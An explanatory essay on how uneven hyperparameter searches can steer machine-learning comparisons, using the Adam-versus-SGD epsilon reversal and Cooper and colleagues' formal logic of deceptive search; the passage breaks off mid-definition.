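# How hyperparameter search can be steered to a chosen conclusion, and what a reader can infer from the runs

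## How a hyperparameter search turns into a research conclusion

Hyperparameter search means training a machine-learning model many times under different settings and keeping the version that scores best. Engineers use it to get good models, and researchers also use it to compare methods. They search for good settings for method A, do the same for method B, put the best result of each in a table and conclude that one method outperforms the other. That conclusion depends on how people designed the two searches as well as on the methods themselves. Method A may come out ahead only because it got the better search.

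### Two loops and three sets of data

A training algorithm adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers inside it, until the network makes few errors on a set of examples. Hyperparameters are settings that have to be in place before training starts, such as the number of layers or the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step). *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the process as a double loop. The inner loop is training, which finds the weights, and the outer loop is the hyperparameter search, or tuning, which looks for the settings under which training produces the best model. A trial is one training run under one hyperparameter setting.

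Write $T(D, \lambda)$ for the model that training produces from data $D$ under hyperparameters $\lambda$. The outer loop looks for the $\lambda$ that minimizes

$$f(\lambda) = M(T(D, \lambda), V),$$

where $M$ measures error and $V$ is a second set of examples, the validation data, which training never touches. The separation matters. Many hyperparameters exist to stop a model from memorizing its training data, for instance by penalizing large weights. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, point out that a search scored on the training objective would always choose the weakest penalty on offer, whatever the data.

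A third set, the test data, is used in neither loop. The trial that wins on the validation data wins partly by luck, so its validation score overstates its performance, and more trials make the overstatement worse. Yoshua Bengio warned in *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) that a search can overfit the validation data just as training can overfit the training data. The usual remedy is to pick the winner by validation score and publish its test score. This corrects the overstatement within each method's search, but it doesn't correct for one method having had a better search than the other.

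Training also involves chance. The weights start at random values and the examples arrive in random order. Both come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Changing only the seed can change a score considerably. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a project that fine-tuned a language model, the researchers repeated one training recipe, changing only the seed. Their benchmark's size, 1,000 items, by itself implies an uncertainty of about 3.4 percentage points either way, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice that. The variation also has no single source that a researcher could control. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports that in an image-generating model, varying only the random noise used during training reproduced about 77% of the usual spread between seeds, and varying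 only the initial weights reproduced about 67%.

### Grid search and random search

A search can try only a finite set of settings. In grid search, a person lists a few values for each hyperparameter and the computer runs every combination. Three hyperparameters with five values each make 125 trials, and a fourth makes 625. The person chooses the bounds and spacing of the values. For learning rates, the spacing is usually logarithmic, with each value a fixed multiple of the last. Franceschi and colleagues describe grid search as very sensitive to how the user defines the grid.

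Random search replaces the list with a probability distribution. The person sets a range for the learning rate, for example 0.00001 to 0.1, and the computer draws values from it evenly on a logarithmic scale. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) argues for this method with an example in which two hyperparameters vary but only one affects the result. A grid of nine trials tests three values of that hyperparameter, each three times, while nine random trials test nine values. Unlike a grid search, random search never stops by itself, as *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) notes, so the person must also set a budget.

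The number of trials a search needs depends on its search space. If a fraction $p$ of the draws would land on a good setting, then $K$ draws find at least one with probability $1 - (1 - p)^K$. Franceschi and colleagues work through a case in which three hyperparameters matter and each must fall in the good half of its range, so $p = 1/8$. A 95% chance of success then takes 23 trials. If another method gets the same 23 trials but its ranges are too wide, so that $p = 1/64$, its chance is only about 30%. Equal budgets therefore don't guarantee equally good searches, and if the space leaves out the good region altogether, no number of trials will find a good setting.

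### From search space to "A outperforms B"

Suppose a group has developed a training algorithm, A, and compares it with a standard one, B, on an image-classification task. The numbers in this example are made up. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights.

| | Method A (new) | Method B (baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters that vary | learning rate, weight decay | learning rate |
| Learning rates tried | 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 | the same five |
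| Weight decays tried | four values | the default |
| Trials | 20 | 5 |
| Metric that picks the best run | validation accuracy | validation accuracy |
| Seeds per setting | one | one |
| Learning rate of the best run | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Test accuracy of the best run | 94.1% | 93.2% |

The group publishes the last row and the sentence "A outperforms B".

The choice of which hyperparameters to vary can change how a whole class of methods looks. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide to tuning, distinguishes the thing under study (here, the choice of algorithm) from "nuisance" hyperparameters, which must be tuned separately for each method if the comparison is to be fair. Anything held fixed adds a caveat to the result. Strictly, the group has shown that A beats B with B's weight decay at its default, but its stated conclusion omits that condition. Franceschi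 and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Yogatama and colleagues classified product reviews as positive or negative. The study tuned logistic regression, a simple and old method, over seven hyperparameters, including how to turn the text into features, which other researchers had fixed in advance. It reached 91.56% accuracy, while two convolutional neural networks, the state of the art at the time, had scored 91.58% and 92.22%.

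The shared list of learning rates may be the least fair line in the table. Google's guide warns that learning rates in two different optimizers are different hyperparameters that share a name, and that the values that work well often differ by several orders of magnitude. B's best run used the highest rate on the list. When the best run is at the edge of the search space, the guide takes this as a sign that the space is too small and advises searching again with wider bounds. Suppose, in the invented case, that a learning rate of 0.03 and a tuned weight decay would have taken B to 94.3%. The same group, using the same code and reporting just as honestly, could then have written that A does not outperform B. Cooper and colleagues reversed a conclusion in this way with real optimizers, just by changing the grid.

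Running more trials for one method also gives it an advantage. If the two methods were equally good, and every trial's score were an independent draw from the same distribution, the best of 20 trials would still beat the best of 5 about 80% of the time.

Even when both methods are scored on the same metric, the group's choice of metric can affect which one ranks higher. Validation accuracy could mean accuracy at the last training step or the highest accuracy at any step, and the second definition favors a method whose accuracy fluctuates more during training. The group could also have ranked the methods by loss, or by the time each took to reach a target. With one seed per setting, nobody can tell whether a gap of 0.9 points would appear again in a second run. The group also chose which runs to report. If it had tried three datasets, it could have reported only the one where A did best, and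 the table would look the same.

### Three people who could have made the table

One researcher cheats. She tried the higher learning rates for B, saw B win, deleted those trials and reported what was left.

Another researcher believes in A, which he invented, and hopes it will win. He kept tuning A when it scored badly, but stopped tuning B after a bad score because he had expected one. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022), a review, lists this "selective tuning of algorithms" among the flaws of study design, and describes researchers fine-tuning their favorites while baselines often go without proper tuning. A list published by Communications of the ACM includes the related failing of crediting a new architecture with gains that came from tuning.

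The third copied B's default learning rates from the code of a well-known earlier paper, where they suited a different network. She had no stake in which method won. Cooper and colleagues observe that researchers often set grid points by rules of thumb from classic papers. The review of irreproducibility describes the same habit across a whole field, where groups reuse an experimental design along with its weak baselines.

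Differences in tuning skill produce similar gaps without any of the three. In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people to tune the same network for the same image task, with the same seed, the same hardware and at most two hours each. Final accuracy rose with experience (a rank correlation of 0.60), and even experts ended up as much as 5% apart. The study was small and covered only one network and one dataset, but practice alone made a larger difference in it than many published improvements do, and the inventor of a method is usually the person most practiced at tuning it.

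A reader who has only the table cannot tell these people apart, because the same 25 trials produced the same two numbers in each case. The table does not show the deleted trials, the hours spent or the copied file that distinguish them. Search ranges and trial counts would at least expose the uneven search, but papers often leave them out. *Show Your Work* (2019), by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, found that in a sample of 50 language-processing papers from 2018, 74% gave the best hyperparameters, 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the bounds of the search. Reporting is worst for baselines. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) found that 94% of the articles it examined did not give the ranges searched for the baselines, and none gave the baselines' best settings. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026), an audit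 of 168 papers in a neighboring field, found that tuning ranges were still among the less reliably reported items.

The difference between the three people matters a great deal for judging the researcher but hardly at all for judging A and B, since B's runs are missing learning rates in all three cases. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *People are missing the point on Wansink* (2018), worried that when critics concentrate on misconduct, honest people with flawed methods are lumped with cheats, and others conclude that their work must be fine because they did not cheat.

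### Why rerunning the experiment does not settle it

Code and logs can let a reader reproduce a result, but a reproducible result can still support a wrong conclusion. Cooper and colleagues define a log as the record of every choice and measurement in a search, including the seeds, the search settings and the time it took, with enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Suppose the group in the invented case publishes the logs of its 25 trials, and a stranger reruns them and gets the same 94.1% and 93.2%. The conclusion is still wrong, because the stranger has repeated the narrow search. The cheat's surviving log could be reproduced as easily as the other two.

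Reruns are still worth having because they catch invented numbers, which the checklists that authors fill in for conferences cannot. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) complains that, with these checklists, a reviewer's assistant can check that a paper claims to report error bars, but not that the error bars came from real runs. Cooper and colleagues call reproducibility necessary but "not sufficient".

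Retraining each winning configuration with ten different seeds measures only how much its score varies under that one setting. The difference between A and B may well be statistically significant, but it would be a difference between a well-tuned A and a badly tuned B. To test the claim that A outperforms B, someone has to change the search settings themselves and see whether the claim still holds. Cooper and colleagues base a formal account of deception on this point, distinguishing when a reader may count such a conclusion as known from when it is only believed.

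Gelman and Loken (2013) describe an earlier version of this problem, from statistics, in *The garden of forking paths*. They imagine a researcher who expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether its questions concern health care or the military. The effect might appear only among men, only among women, or only as a difference between the two, and each outcome would have a plausible explanation. The researcher runs only one test, chosen because it seems to suit the data. Different data would have led to a different and equally reasonable test, so the reported significance level means much less than it appears to. The hopeful researcher is in the same position. He ran one search for B and stopped, but if B had come out ahead, he would have gone back to tuning A.

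Tuning differs from the research Gelman and Loken describe, where running many tests and reporting the best is the plain form of the abuse. Running many trials and keeping the best is the purpose of tuning, and the trouble comes from doing it unevenly across the methods being compared. Gelman and Loken also say that multiple analyses would matter little where real differences are large and measurement is precise. That is less reassuring in machine learning, because the settings can change the result so much. Over 320 random hyperparameter settings, the network that Anand and colleagues used averaged 41.8% accuracy with a spread of 24.3 points. On the other hand, someone who doubts that A outperforms B can widen B's range of learning rates and train it again, if they can pay for the computing time, whereas a psychologist who doubts a finding may need to recruit new subjects.

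## Adam against SGD: the same comparison with two search grids

Two research groups did this to a well-known comparison of training algorithms, and both times the ranking disappeared. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) had compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest standard algorithm, with newer "adaptive" ones such as Adam, and concluded that the adaptive algorithms produce models that do worse on new data.

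These experiments date from 2017 to 2021 and used small networks, so they are a poor basis for choosing a training algorithm for a large model. The case is still useful because we can predict with a few lines of algebra, before training anything, which search will overturn the conclusion.

### SGD, momentum and Adam

Researchers call the rule that changes the weights at each training step an optimizer. Every optimizer here starts from the gradient, which holds one number for each weight: the rate at which the error would rise if that weight increased. Training estimates it from a small batch of examples. SGD moves each weight a little way in the opposite direction. Write $w_t$ for the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate:

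$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Momentum adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous move. Its simplest version, heavy ball, is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t + \beta\,(w_t - w_{t-1}).$$

If the gradient stayed the same from step to step, the moves with $\beta = 0.9$ would grow to ten times the size of SGD's. Where the gradient keeps changing sign, successive moves largely cancel.

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, added a separate scale for each weight. Adam uses two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square. Each step moves both a small fraction of the way toward their latest values:

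$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

Both start at zero and are therefore too small at first. Dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ corrects this and gives $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. The update is then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}.$$

The division cancels the scale of the gradient. Multiplying every gradient by 100 leaves the step the same, apart from the tiny effect of $\epsilon$, a constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. A weight with small gradients moves about as far as a weight with large ones, and the learning rate roughly caps how far either can move in one step. Adam is adaptive in this sense. Two older optimizers, AdaGrad and RMSProp, scale the steps in a similar way. Kingma and Ba recommended $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon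 = 10^{-8}$.

### The 2017 comparison

Wilson and colleagues trained a VGG network (later work calls it VGG16), a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They compared SGD and heavy ball with AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam. They wrote that a grid search over all the hyperparameters was infeasible, even with industrial resources. They had found that the initial learning rate and the schedule for lowering it mattered most, so they tuned those and left the rest at their defaults.

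For the learning rate, they started with five values, each roughly half the one before. If the best value was at either end of the grid, they added more values until it wasn't. SGD's final grid ran from 0.01 to 2, with the best result at 0.5. Adam's ran from 0.00005 to 0.005, with the best at 0.0003.

This careful study avoids the fault in the invented comparison of A and B, where B's best learning rate was at the edge of a list that suited A. Each optimizer got its own range and a similar number of trials, and the group ran each experiment five times from different random starting weights. SGD had a test error of 7.65%, and the best adaptive optimizer, RMSProp, had 9.60%. That gap is about ten times the standard deviation between runs. Results on three language tasks also favored SGD, though sometimes by very little. On one parsing test, SGD's best score was 91.24 and Adam's was 91.11. The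 group also reported that all the optimizers needed the same amount of tuning, contrary to the common view that Adam needs less.

Their conclusion was broad. The experiments, they wrote, showed that "adaptive methods are not advantageous for machine learning".

They listed $\epsilon$ among the tunable hyperparameters but left it out of their table of update rules, saying in a note that its only purpose is to keep a matrix invertible, which here means avoiding division by zero. That is a fair description of $\epsilon$ at $10^{-8}$, but it has a different effect at other values.

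### What a large epsilon does to Adam

If two weights have constant gradients of 0.01 and 0.0001, $\hat m_t$ equals each weight's gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ equals its absolute value, so the length of each step is easy to calculate.

| Optimizer | Step for gradient 0.01 | Step for gradient 0.0001 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ | 1.00 η | 1.00 η | 1 |
| Adam, $\epsilon = 0.001$ | 0.91 η | 0.091 η | 10 |
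| Adam, $\epsilon = 1$ | 0.0099 η | 0.0001 η | 99 |
| SGD | 0.01 η | 0.0001 η | 100 |

As $\epsilon$ grows, the per-weight scaling fades out. The general argument takes three steps. When $\epsilon$ is far larger than $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, the denominator is practically $\epsilon$, so each move is about $-(\eta/\epsilon)\,\hat m_t$. The correction for starting at zero soon stops mattering (with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ it is below 1% after 44 steps), so $m_t$ can replace $\hat m_t$. Now rearrange $m_t$ as $\beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t$. The part with $m_{t-1}$ is just $\beta_1$ times the previous move, which leaves

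$$w_{t+1} \approx w_t - \frac{\eta\,(1-\beta_1)}{\epsilon}\, g_t + \beta_1 (w_t - w_{t-1}).$$

This is heavy ball with momentum $\beta_1$ and learning rate $\eta(1-\beta_1)/\epsilon$. Some people define momentum with a running average like Adam's, which makes the learning rate $\eta/\epsilon$.

The formula also shows why adding a few values of $\epsilon$ to the 2017 grid would not reveal this. Heavy ball did best on that grid at a learning rate of 0.5, with momentum fixed at 0.9. To copy that run with $\epsilon = 10^4$, Adam needs a learning rate of 50,000. The highest rate on Adam's list was 0.005, which at the same $\epsilon$ would act like a heavy-ball rate of $5 \times 10^{-8}$, and the network would hardly train. A person who raised $\epsilon$ without raising the learning rate would conclude that large values of $\epsilon$ work badly.

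### The ranking disappears

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got the original ranking with the original protocol. When they also tuned $\epsilon$ and the momentum setting, the optimizers reached nearly the same test error. The searches were small, with 24 and then 16 trials per optimizer.

They had a theoretical reason to expect this, which they call an inclusion relationship. One optimizer includes another if some choice of its hyperparameters imitates the other arbitrarily closely. Heavy ball includes SGD, because setting $\beta = 0$ removes the momentum term. Adam includes heavy ball by the algebra above. With an unlimited search, the more general optimizer should never do worse, because it can imitate the other. When an experiment shows Adam losing to momentum, the tuning has missed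 good settings for Adam or has had too few trials to find them.

Choi and colleagues used budgets of 10, 50 or 100 trials. Across their experiments, the best values of $\epsilon$, a hyperparameter that most people never tune, spanned ten orders of magnitude. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, momentum reached 76.5% accuracy and an adaptive optimizer reached 77.1%.

The 77.1% on ImageNet belongs to NAdam, a variant of Adam that uses Nesterov momentum. Nesterov's method measures the gradient a little ahead of the current weights, at the point where momentum is about to carry them. The winning run had $\epsilon = 9{,}475$. At that value the squared-gradient term almost certainly has next to no effect, so the run was effectively Nesterov momentum. The result contradicts the claim that optimizers of the Adam family lose to momentum on image tasks, but it provides very little evidence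 about whether per-weight scaling helps.

### A reversal known in advance

In 2021, Cooper and colleagues revisited the same experiment to get an example of a search that could support opposite conclusions. They write that they were certain of getting one before they ran anything, because they knew that Adam with a large enough $\epsilon$ behaves like heavy ball.

They copied the 2017 configuration, including the batches of 128 images and momentum of 0.9, and compared SGD, heavy ball and Adam. In one search they tuned the learning rate on a powers-of-two grid and left Adam's other settings unchanged. In the other they also tuned $\epsilon$, with values as high as $10^{12}$. They ran every setting five times and drew error bars of two standard deviations in each direction.

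In the figure from the narrow search, Adam is clearly behind, and a reader would conclude that non-adaptive optimizers outperform adaptive ones. The same reader would conclude that there is no such advantage from the wide search's figure, where all three optimizers are level. The error bars cover only run-to-run variation, so they don't help a reader choose between the figures.

In the wider search, the group picked the settings with the highest *test* accuracy rather than validation accuracy, and Adam's grid had many more points than SGD's, so Adam had more chances to score well by luck. Both choices favor Adam, and they would be serious flaws in a paper claiming that Adam is better. But the second figure only has to show that Adam isn't worse, and the algebra gives an independent reason to believe that. Choi and colleagues had also found the two nearly equal in their own searches.

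Cooper and colleagues used the two figures as the running example in their formal account of deception, and later reran the comparison with a search designed to resist steering.

The steering took very little effort. Even someone with no preference could have reached either conclusion, depending on whether they saw $\epsilon$ as a hyperparameter to tune or as a small constant that prevents division by zero.

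### Two grids of round numbers

Cooper and colleagues' other example does not rely on manipulating $\epsilon$. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of language model that processes text one word at a time, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They compared Nesterov momentum with heavy ball, tuning only the learning rate. One grid was 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40, and the other was 10, 20, 30, 40. They repeated each combination of optimizer and grid ten times.

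With the nine-point grid, Nesterov came out ahead. With the four-point grid, heavy ball did.

Neither list would look suspicious in a paper. Both cover the high learning rates, give the two optimizers the same values to try, and seem like something a person would type in without much thought. Using the same grid for both optimizers did not prevent a biased comparison here, because a coarse grid can happen to include a value near one optimizer's best learning rate but none near the other's.

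The finer grid includes every value in the coarser one. Apart from run-to-run noise, adding values can't worsen either optimizer's best result, so Nesterov must have gained more from the extra values than heavy ball did. A reader with both logs should lean toward the finer grid's result, but would want to see an even finer grid. A reader with only the four-point result can't tell that it needs correcting.

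### Is Adam with a huge epsilon still Adam?

An obvious objection to the CIFAR-10 reversal is that it doesn't address what Wilson and colleagues asked, which was whether adaptive optimizers do worse. Their critics changed a setting until the optimizer was no longer adaptive, found that it now did as well as momentum, and concluded that adaptive optimizers don't do worse. On this view, both optimizers in the second figure are effectively heavy ball.

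Choi and colleagues answer by defining an optimizer as an update rule together with the hyperparameters that a person is free to set. If $\epsilon$ is free, then Adam with $\epsilon = 10^{12}$ is still Adam, just as heavy ball with $\beta = 0$ is still heavy ball. This definition fits common practice, in which people choose a named optimizer from a software library and then tune it. It also avoids the need to pick a value of $\epsilon$ at which Adam stops being Adam. Any such cutoff would look arbitrary, because the table of step lengths shows no natural one and the best values span ten orders of magnitude.

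If a search must cover every free hyperparameter, as this definition implies, a general optimizer can hardly lose, however hard it is to use. Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, object that an inclusion relationship doesn't show how hard good settings are to find. They argue that comparing the best attainable results assumes an infinite tuning budget, and they point out that Choi and colleagues chose search spaces by hand for each dataset. The small searches on CIFAR-10 partly address the objection about budgets, but not the one about hand-picked search spaces.

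"Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning" defines an optimizer as an update rule together with a probability distribution over its hyperparameters, which specifies where to search. Under this definition, Adam with $\epsilon = 10^{12}$ counts only if the distribution includes that value. The paper uses random searches on nine tasks to compare how likely each optimizer is to be the best at each search budget. Adam with only the learning rate tuned and $\epsilon$ at its default was the most reliable choice, even at large budgets. The paper therefore recommends Adam after tuning only its learning rate, whereas another group advised against Adam after tuning little more than that.

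Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Progress Have We Made in Neural Network Training?*, object to that method too. They think random search exaggerates the compute needed to tune a sensitive optimizer like SGD, because it runs every bad setting to the end, while a person would stop a run that was plainly failing. They also note that the CIFAR-100 comparisons by Sivaprasad and colleagues stayed below 50% accuracy, a range few users care about. With Hyperband, a search method that stops poor trials early, Xiong and colleagues found that all their optimizers were competitive on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and that the adaptive ones were generally better on harder tasks such as language processing.

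The complaint about renaming is right if the claim being tested is that per-weight scaling hurts. The large-$\epsilon$ runs are not evidence against that claim and even weakly support it, because in the replication Adam caught up when a large $\epsilon$ switched the scaling off. But the runs do refute the claim that a person who uses Adam will get a worse image classifier than a person who uses SGD, since the Adam user could have set $\epsilon$ differently. Wilson and colleagues made their claim about "adaptive methods" without specifying which of the two they meant. The complaint doesn't apply to the WikiText-2 example, where neither optimizer was set to behave like the other.

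### The narrower claim that survives

Cooper and colleagues suggest that a claim restricted to small values of $\epsilon$, the ones meant for numerical stability, might not have been reversed. Their own runs support this, because tuning $\epsilon$ over a range of small values still gave results like those of 2017. The conclusion changed only when the range included values so large that most users would have assumed they were mistakes.

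Even the restricted claim holds only for the learning-rate schedules that Wilson and colleagues tried. They had tuned the schedule and written that no decay scheme could fix the way adaptive optimizers stalled at high learning rates. But when Choi and colleagues kept the other settings from 2017 and tuned only the schedule, over their own search space, the optimizers again performed equally well.

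The part of the CIFAR-10 result that still holds is roughly that, on this network, with $\epsilon$ close to its default and the learning rate falling on the kind of schedule used in 2017, adaptive optimizers end with a higher test error than SGD or heavy ball. Three groups have now observed this, and it would have been useful to anyone training that network with those defaults, but it doesn't justify general advice about machine learning.

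The 2017 paper also proves a result that does not depend on hyperparameter search, though the proof leaves out $\epsilon$. Wilson and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which one feature of each example reveals the correct label, two features are always 1, and the rest are unique to single examples and therefore useless for new ones. Adaptive optimizers give every relevant feature a weight of the same size. On a new example, the two constant features then outweigh the informative one, so the model always predicts "positive" and can be wrong on almost half of all new examples. SGD finds a solution that makes no mistakes as long as the two classes are not too unbalanced. If $\epsilon$ is large enough in the same problem and the learning rate is set to match, Adam behaves like heavy ball and reaches the solution that SGD finds.

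## When a believed result counts as known: the logic of a steered search

If two readers each saw a different one of the two CIFAR-10 figures, they would have equally good evidence for opposite conclusions about which optimizers are better. Cooper and colleagues built a small formal logic to explain why neither reader's belief counts as knowledge, even though one of them must be right.

### Searches, logs and a rule for drawing conclusions

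The logic starts from a procedure that Cooper and colleagues call epistemic hyperparameter optimization, which is a pair $(\mathcal{H}, \mathcal{F})$. $\mathcal{H}$ is a set of searches, each with a training algorithm, a model, a dataset and the search settings a person may use. Running a search produces a log, and $\mathcal{F}$ is a rule that takes a set of logs and returns a set of conclusions.

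In the CIFAR-10 case, $\mathcal{H}$ contains searches for SGD, heavy ball and Adam. Let $p$ be the statement "non-adaptive optimizers have higher test accuracy than adaptive ones". A naive $\mathcal{F}$ compares the best runs and returns $p$ if SGD or heavy ball is clearly ahead of Adam, and not-$p$ otherwise. A more careful rule could include a significance test. Papers rarely state their rule, and readers usually supply one themselves when they look at the table. An engineer who only wants a good model to deploy doesn't need $\mathcal{F}$, because the search itself produces the model.

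### A demon with a computing budget

Descartes imagined an evil genius using all its power to deceive him, to find out which of his beliefs he could still trust. Cooper and colleagues adapt the idea to hyperparameter search, using a demon with much more limited powers. The demon holds a set of logs. At each point it can run another search with any allowed settings and any seed, erase some of its logs, or stop and hand over those that remain.

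The demon cannot forge a log or rig the random number generator. It may pick seed 7 over seed 8, but it doesn't know beforehand which will give the better run. It can only erase a result after seeing it.

The three people who could have made the table of methods A and B all stay within these rules. The cheat erased logs, and the other two chose settings. None of them has to share the demon's intentions, because the demon only stands for every set of logs somebody could have ended up with.

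A strategy, $\sigma$, tells the demon what to do next given the logs it has. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the logs it starts with, $\sigma[\mathcal{L}]$ for the logs it hands over and $\tau_\sigma(\mathcal{L})$ for the time its searches take. An outcome $q$ is possible within $t$, written $\Diamond_t\, q$, if some strategy satisfies both

$$\Pr(\sigma[\mathcal{L}] \models q) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[\tau_\sigma(\mathcal{L})] \le t,$$

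where $\models$ means that the logs make $q$ true. So the demon has to be certain of getting its outcome, but only its average time has to fit the budget.

Suppose a search takes two hours and produces the log the demon wants one time in twenty. The demon runs it, erases the failures and tries again. It eventually succeeds with probability 1, after an average of 20 runs, or 40 hours, so the outcome counts as possible within 40 hours. If 40 hours were a strict deadline, the demon would fail about 36% of the time, and hardly any outcome that depends on chance would count as possible.

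Cooper and colleagues suggest setting $t$ to the longest time people would consider reasonable for the search. Without a limit, the demon could eventually produce any result that has some fixed chance on each attempt, so a cautious reader could conclude very little. The same definition works with energy in place of time.

### Belief, and the condition against deception

$\mathcal{B}p$ means that the reader concludes $p$ from the logs, or formally that $p$ is in $\mathcal{F}(\mathcal{L})$. Three axioms, which come from the logician Raymond Smullyan's work on idealized reasoners, keep the reader sensible:

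- The reader believes every logical truth, such as "A outperforms B or it doesn't".
- A reader who believes $p$, and believes that $p$ implies $q$, also believes $q$.
- The reader never believes both $p$ and not-$p$, which in symbols is $\neg(\mathcal{B}p \wedge \mathcal{B}\neg p)$.

The axioms allow the reader to have no opinion about $p$. They also omit the rule that everything the reader believes is true, because that rule would make the reader infallible.

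A procedure is non-deceptive for a budget $t$ if it satisfies these axioms and, for every statement $p$,

$$\neg(\Diamond_t\, \mathcal{B}p \;\wedge\; \Diamond_t\, \mathcal{B}\neg p).$$

If the demon can bring the reader to believe $p$ within $t$, it must not also be able to bring the reader to believe not-$p$ within $t$. The consistency axiom is much weaker, because it concerns one set of logs at a time. The naive reader of the CIFAR-10 figures satisfies the axiom with either figure, but fails the new condition. Starting with no logs, the demon can run the narrow search and stop, so that the reader believes $p$, or run the wide search and stop, so that the reader believes not-$p$. If random variation spoils either result, the demon erases the log and repeats the search.

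An early version of the paper gives running times for a smaller example, in which Cooper and colleagues trained a simple classifier on images of handwritten digits. A grid with learning rates a factor of two apart took about 2 hours and 20 minutes to search and put Nesterov momentum ahead, while one with rates a factor of ten apart took about 1 hour and 10 minutes and put heavy ball ahead. The procedure is therefore deceptive for any budget that comfortably covers the longer search. With a budget of 90 minutes, these two searches would not show that it is deceptive, though some shorter pair might. A larger budget $t$ gives the demon more strategies and makes it harder for a procedure to be non-deceptive, so any claim that a procedure is non-deceptive has to state the budget.

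### From belief to knowledge

Cooper and colleagues say that if the condition fails for $p$, a reader who has concluded $p$ cannot claim to know it, because an adversary could have controlled what the reader believed. This applies even if $p$ is true and no adversary was involved.

The early version cites the philosopher Edmund Gettier here to support the point that a result can be correct "for the wrong reasons". In 1963 Gettier attacked the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief was justified and true, but it wasn't knowledge.

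The invented comparison of A and B can produce a similar case. Suppose that A does outperform B when both are well tuned. A reader who believed this because of the published table was right, and had evidence that anyone could reproduce. But the reader was right by luck, because B's search lacked the higher learning rates and the group could have published the same table even if B had been the better method.

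Gettier's cases are only partly comparable, because they require a true belief and the condition against deception doesn't mention truth. The safety condition, which Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have defended in different versions, is closer. Roughly, a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. In terms of possible worlds, the belief has to be true in all nearby worlds where the person forms it in the same way.

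Applying this to optimizers takes some care, because whether SGD beats Adam on CIFAR-10 doesn't depend on which grid someone searched. If it is true that SGD wins, it is true in all the nearby worlds, so a reader's belief in it would count as safe however badly they arrived at it. Mathematics raises the same difficulty. Someone could guess a theorem by tossing a coin, and their belief would count as safe because the theorem could not have been false. A common repair is to require that the method used to form the belief could not easily have led to a false belief about this question or similar ones.

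With that repair, a deceptive procedure is unsafe as long as the demon's strategies could easily have happened. Such a procedure could have led the reader to believe $p$ and could also have led the reader to believe not-$p$, one of which must be false.

Some search choices that change the conclusion are easy to make by accident. In the early version of their paper, Cooper and colleagues replaced the learning rates 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.01 from the 2017 study with 1.5, 0.75, 0.375, 0.15 and 0.025, and the best optimizer changed from plain SGD to heavy ball. Anyone might have chosen either list. Setting $\epsilon$ to $10^{12}$ and scaling the learning rate to match takes no more computing time than many ordinary searches, but few people would do it without having worked through the algebra. Computing time is therefore only a rough measure of how easily a result could have come about,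 but people can estimate it.

### Consistently wrong

A procedure can satisfy the condition and still give false conclusions. For example, a reader could conclude that Adam is worse than SGD, and accept everything that follows logically from that, no matter what the logs contain. This reader satisfies all three axioms. The demon can never make them believe the opposite, so the procedure is non-deceptive for every $t$.

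The list of allowed settings, which is part of the procedure, provides a more realistic case. If the list permits only small values of $\epsilon$, the demon can't produce the second CIFAR-10 figure. Suppose that every search under those rules puts Adam behind. A reader could then conclude that adaptive optimizers are worse in general, and nobody could steer them to the opposite conclusion, but theirs would still be too broad. A bug that slowed Adam down in every run would have the same effect. The condition guarantees only that the reader won't reach contradictory beliefs from different sets of logs. To reach the truth, the reader also needs the allowed list to include good settings for every method, and the code and data to be sound.

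So non-deception is at most necessary for knowledge, and only if we accept the demon's budget as a measure of what could easily have happened. With a large enough $t$, a procedure can count as deceptive because of a strategy that no researcher would ever have followed.

### A reader whom the demon cannot steer

Cooper and colleagues prove that any naive reasoner can be turned into one that meets the condition. Write $\mathcal{B}_n$ for the naive reasoner's beliefs and $\mathcal{B}_*$ for those of a defended reasoner, and define

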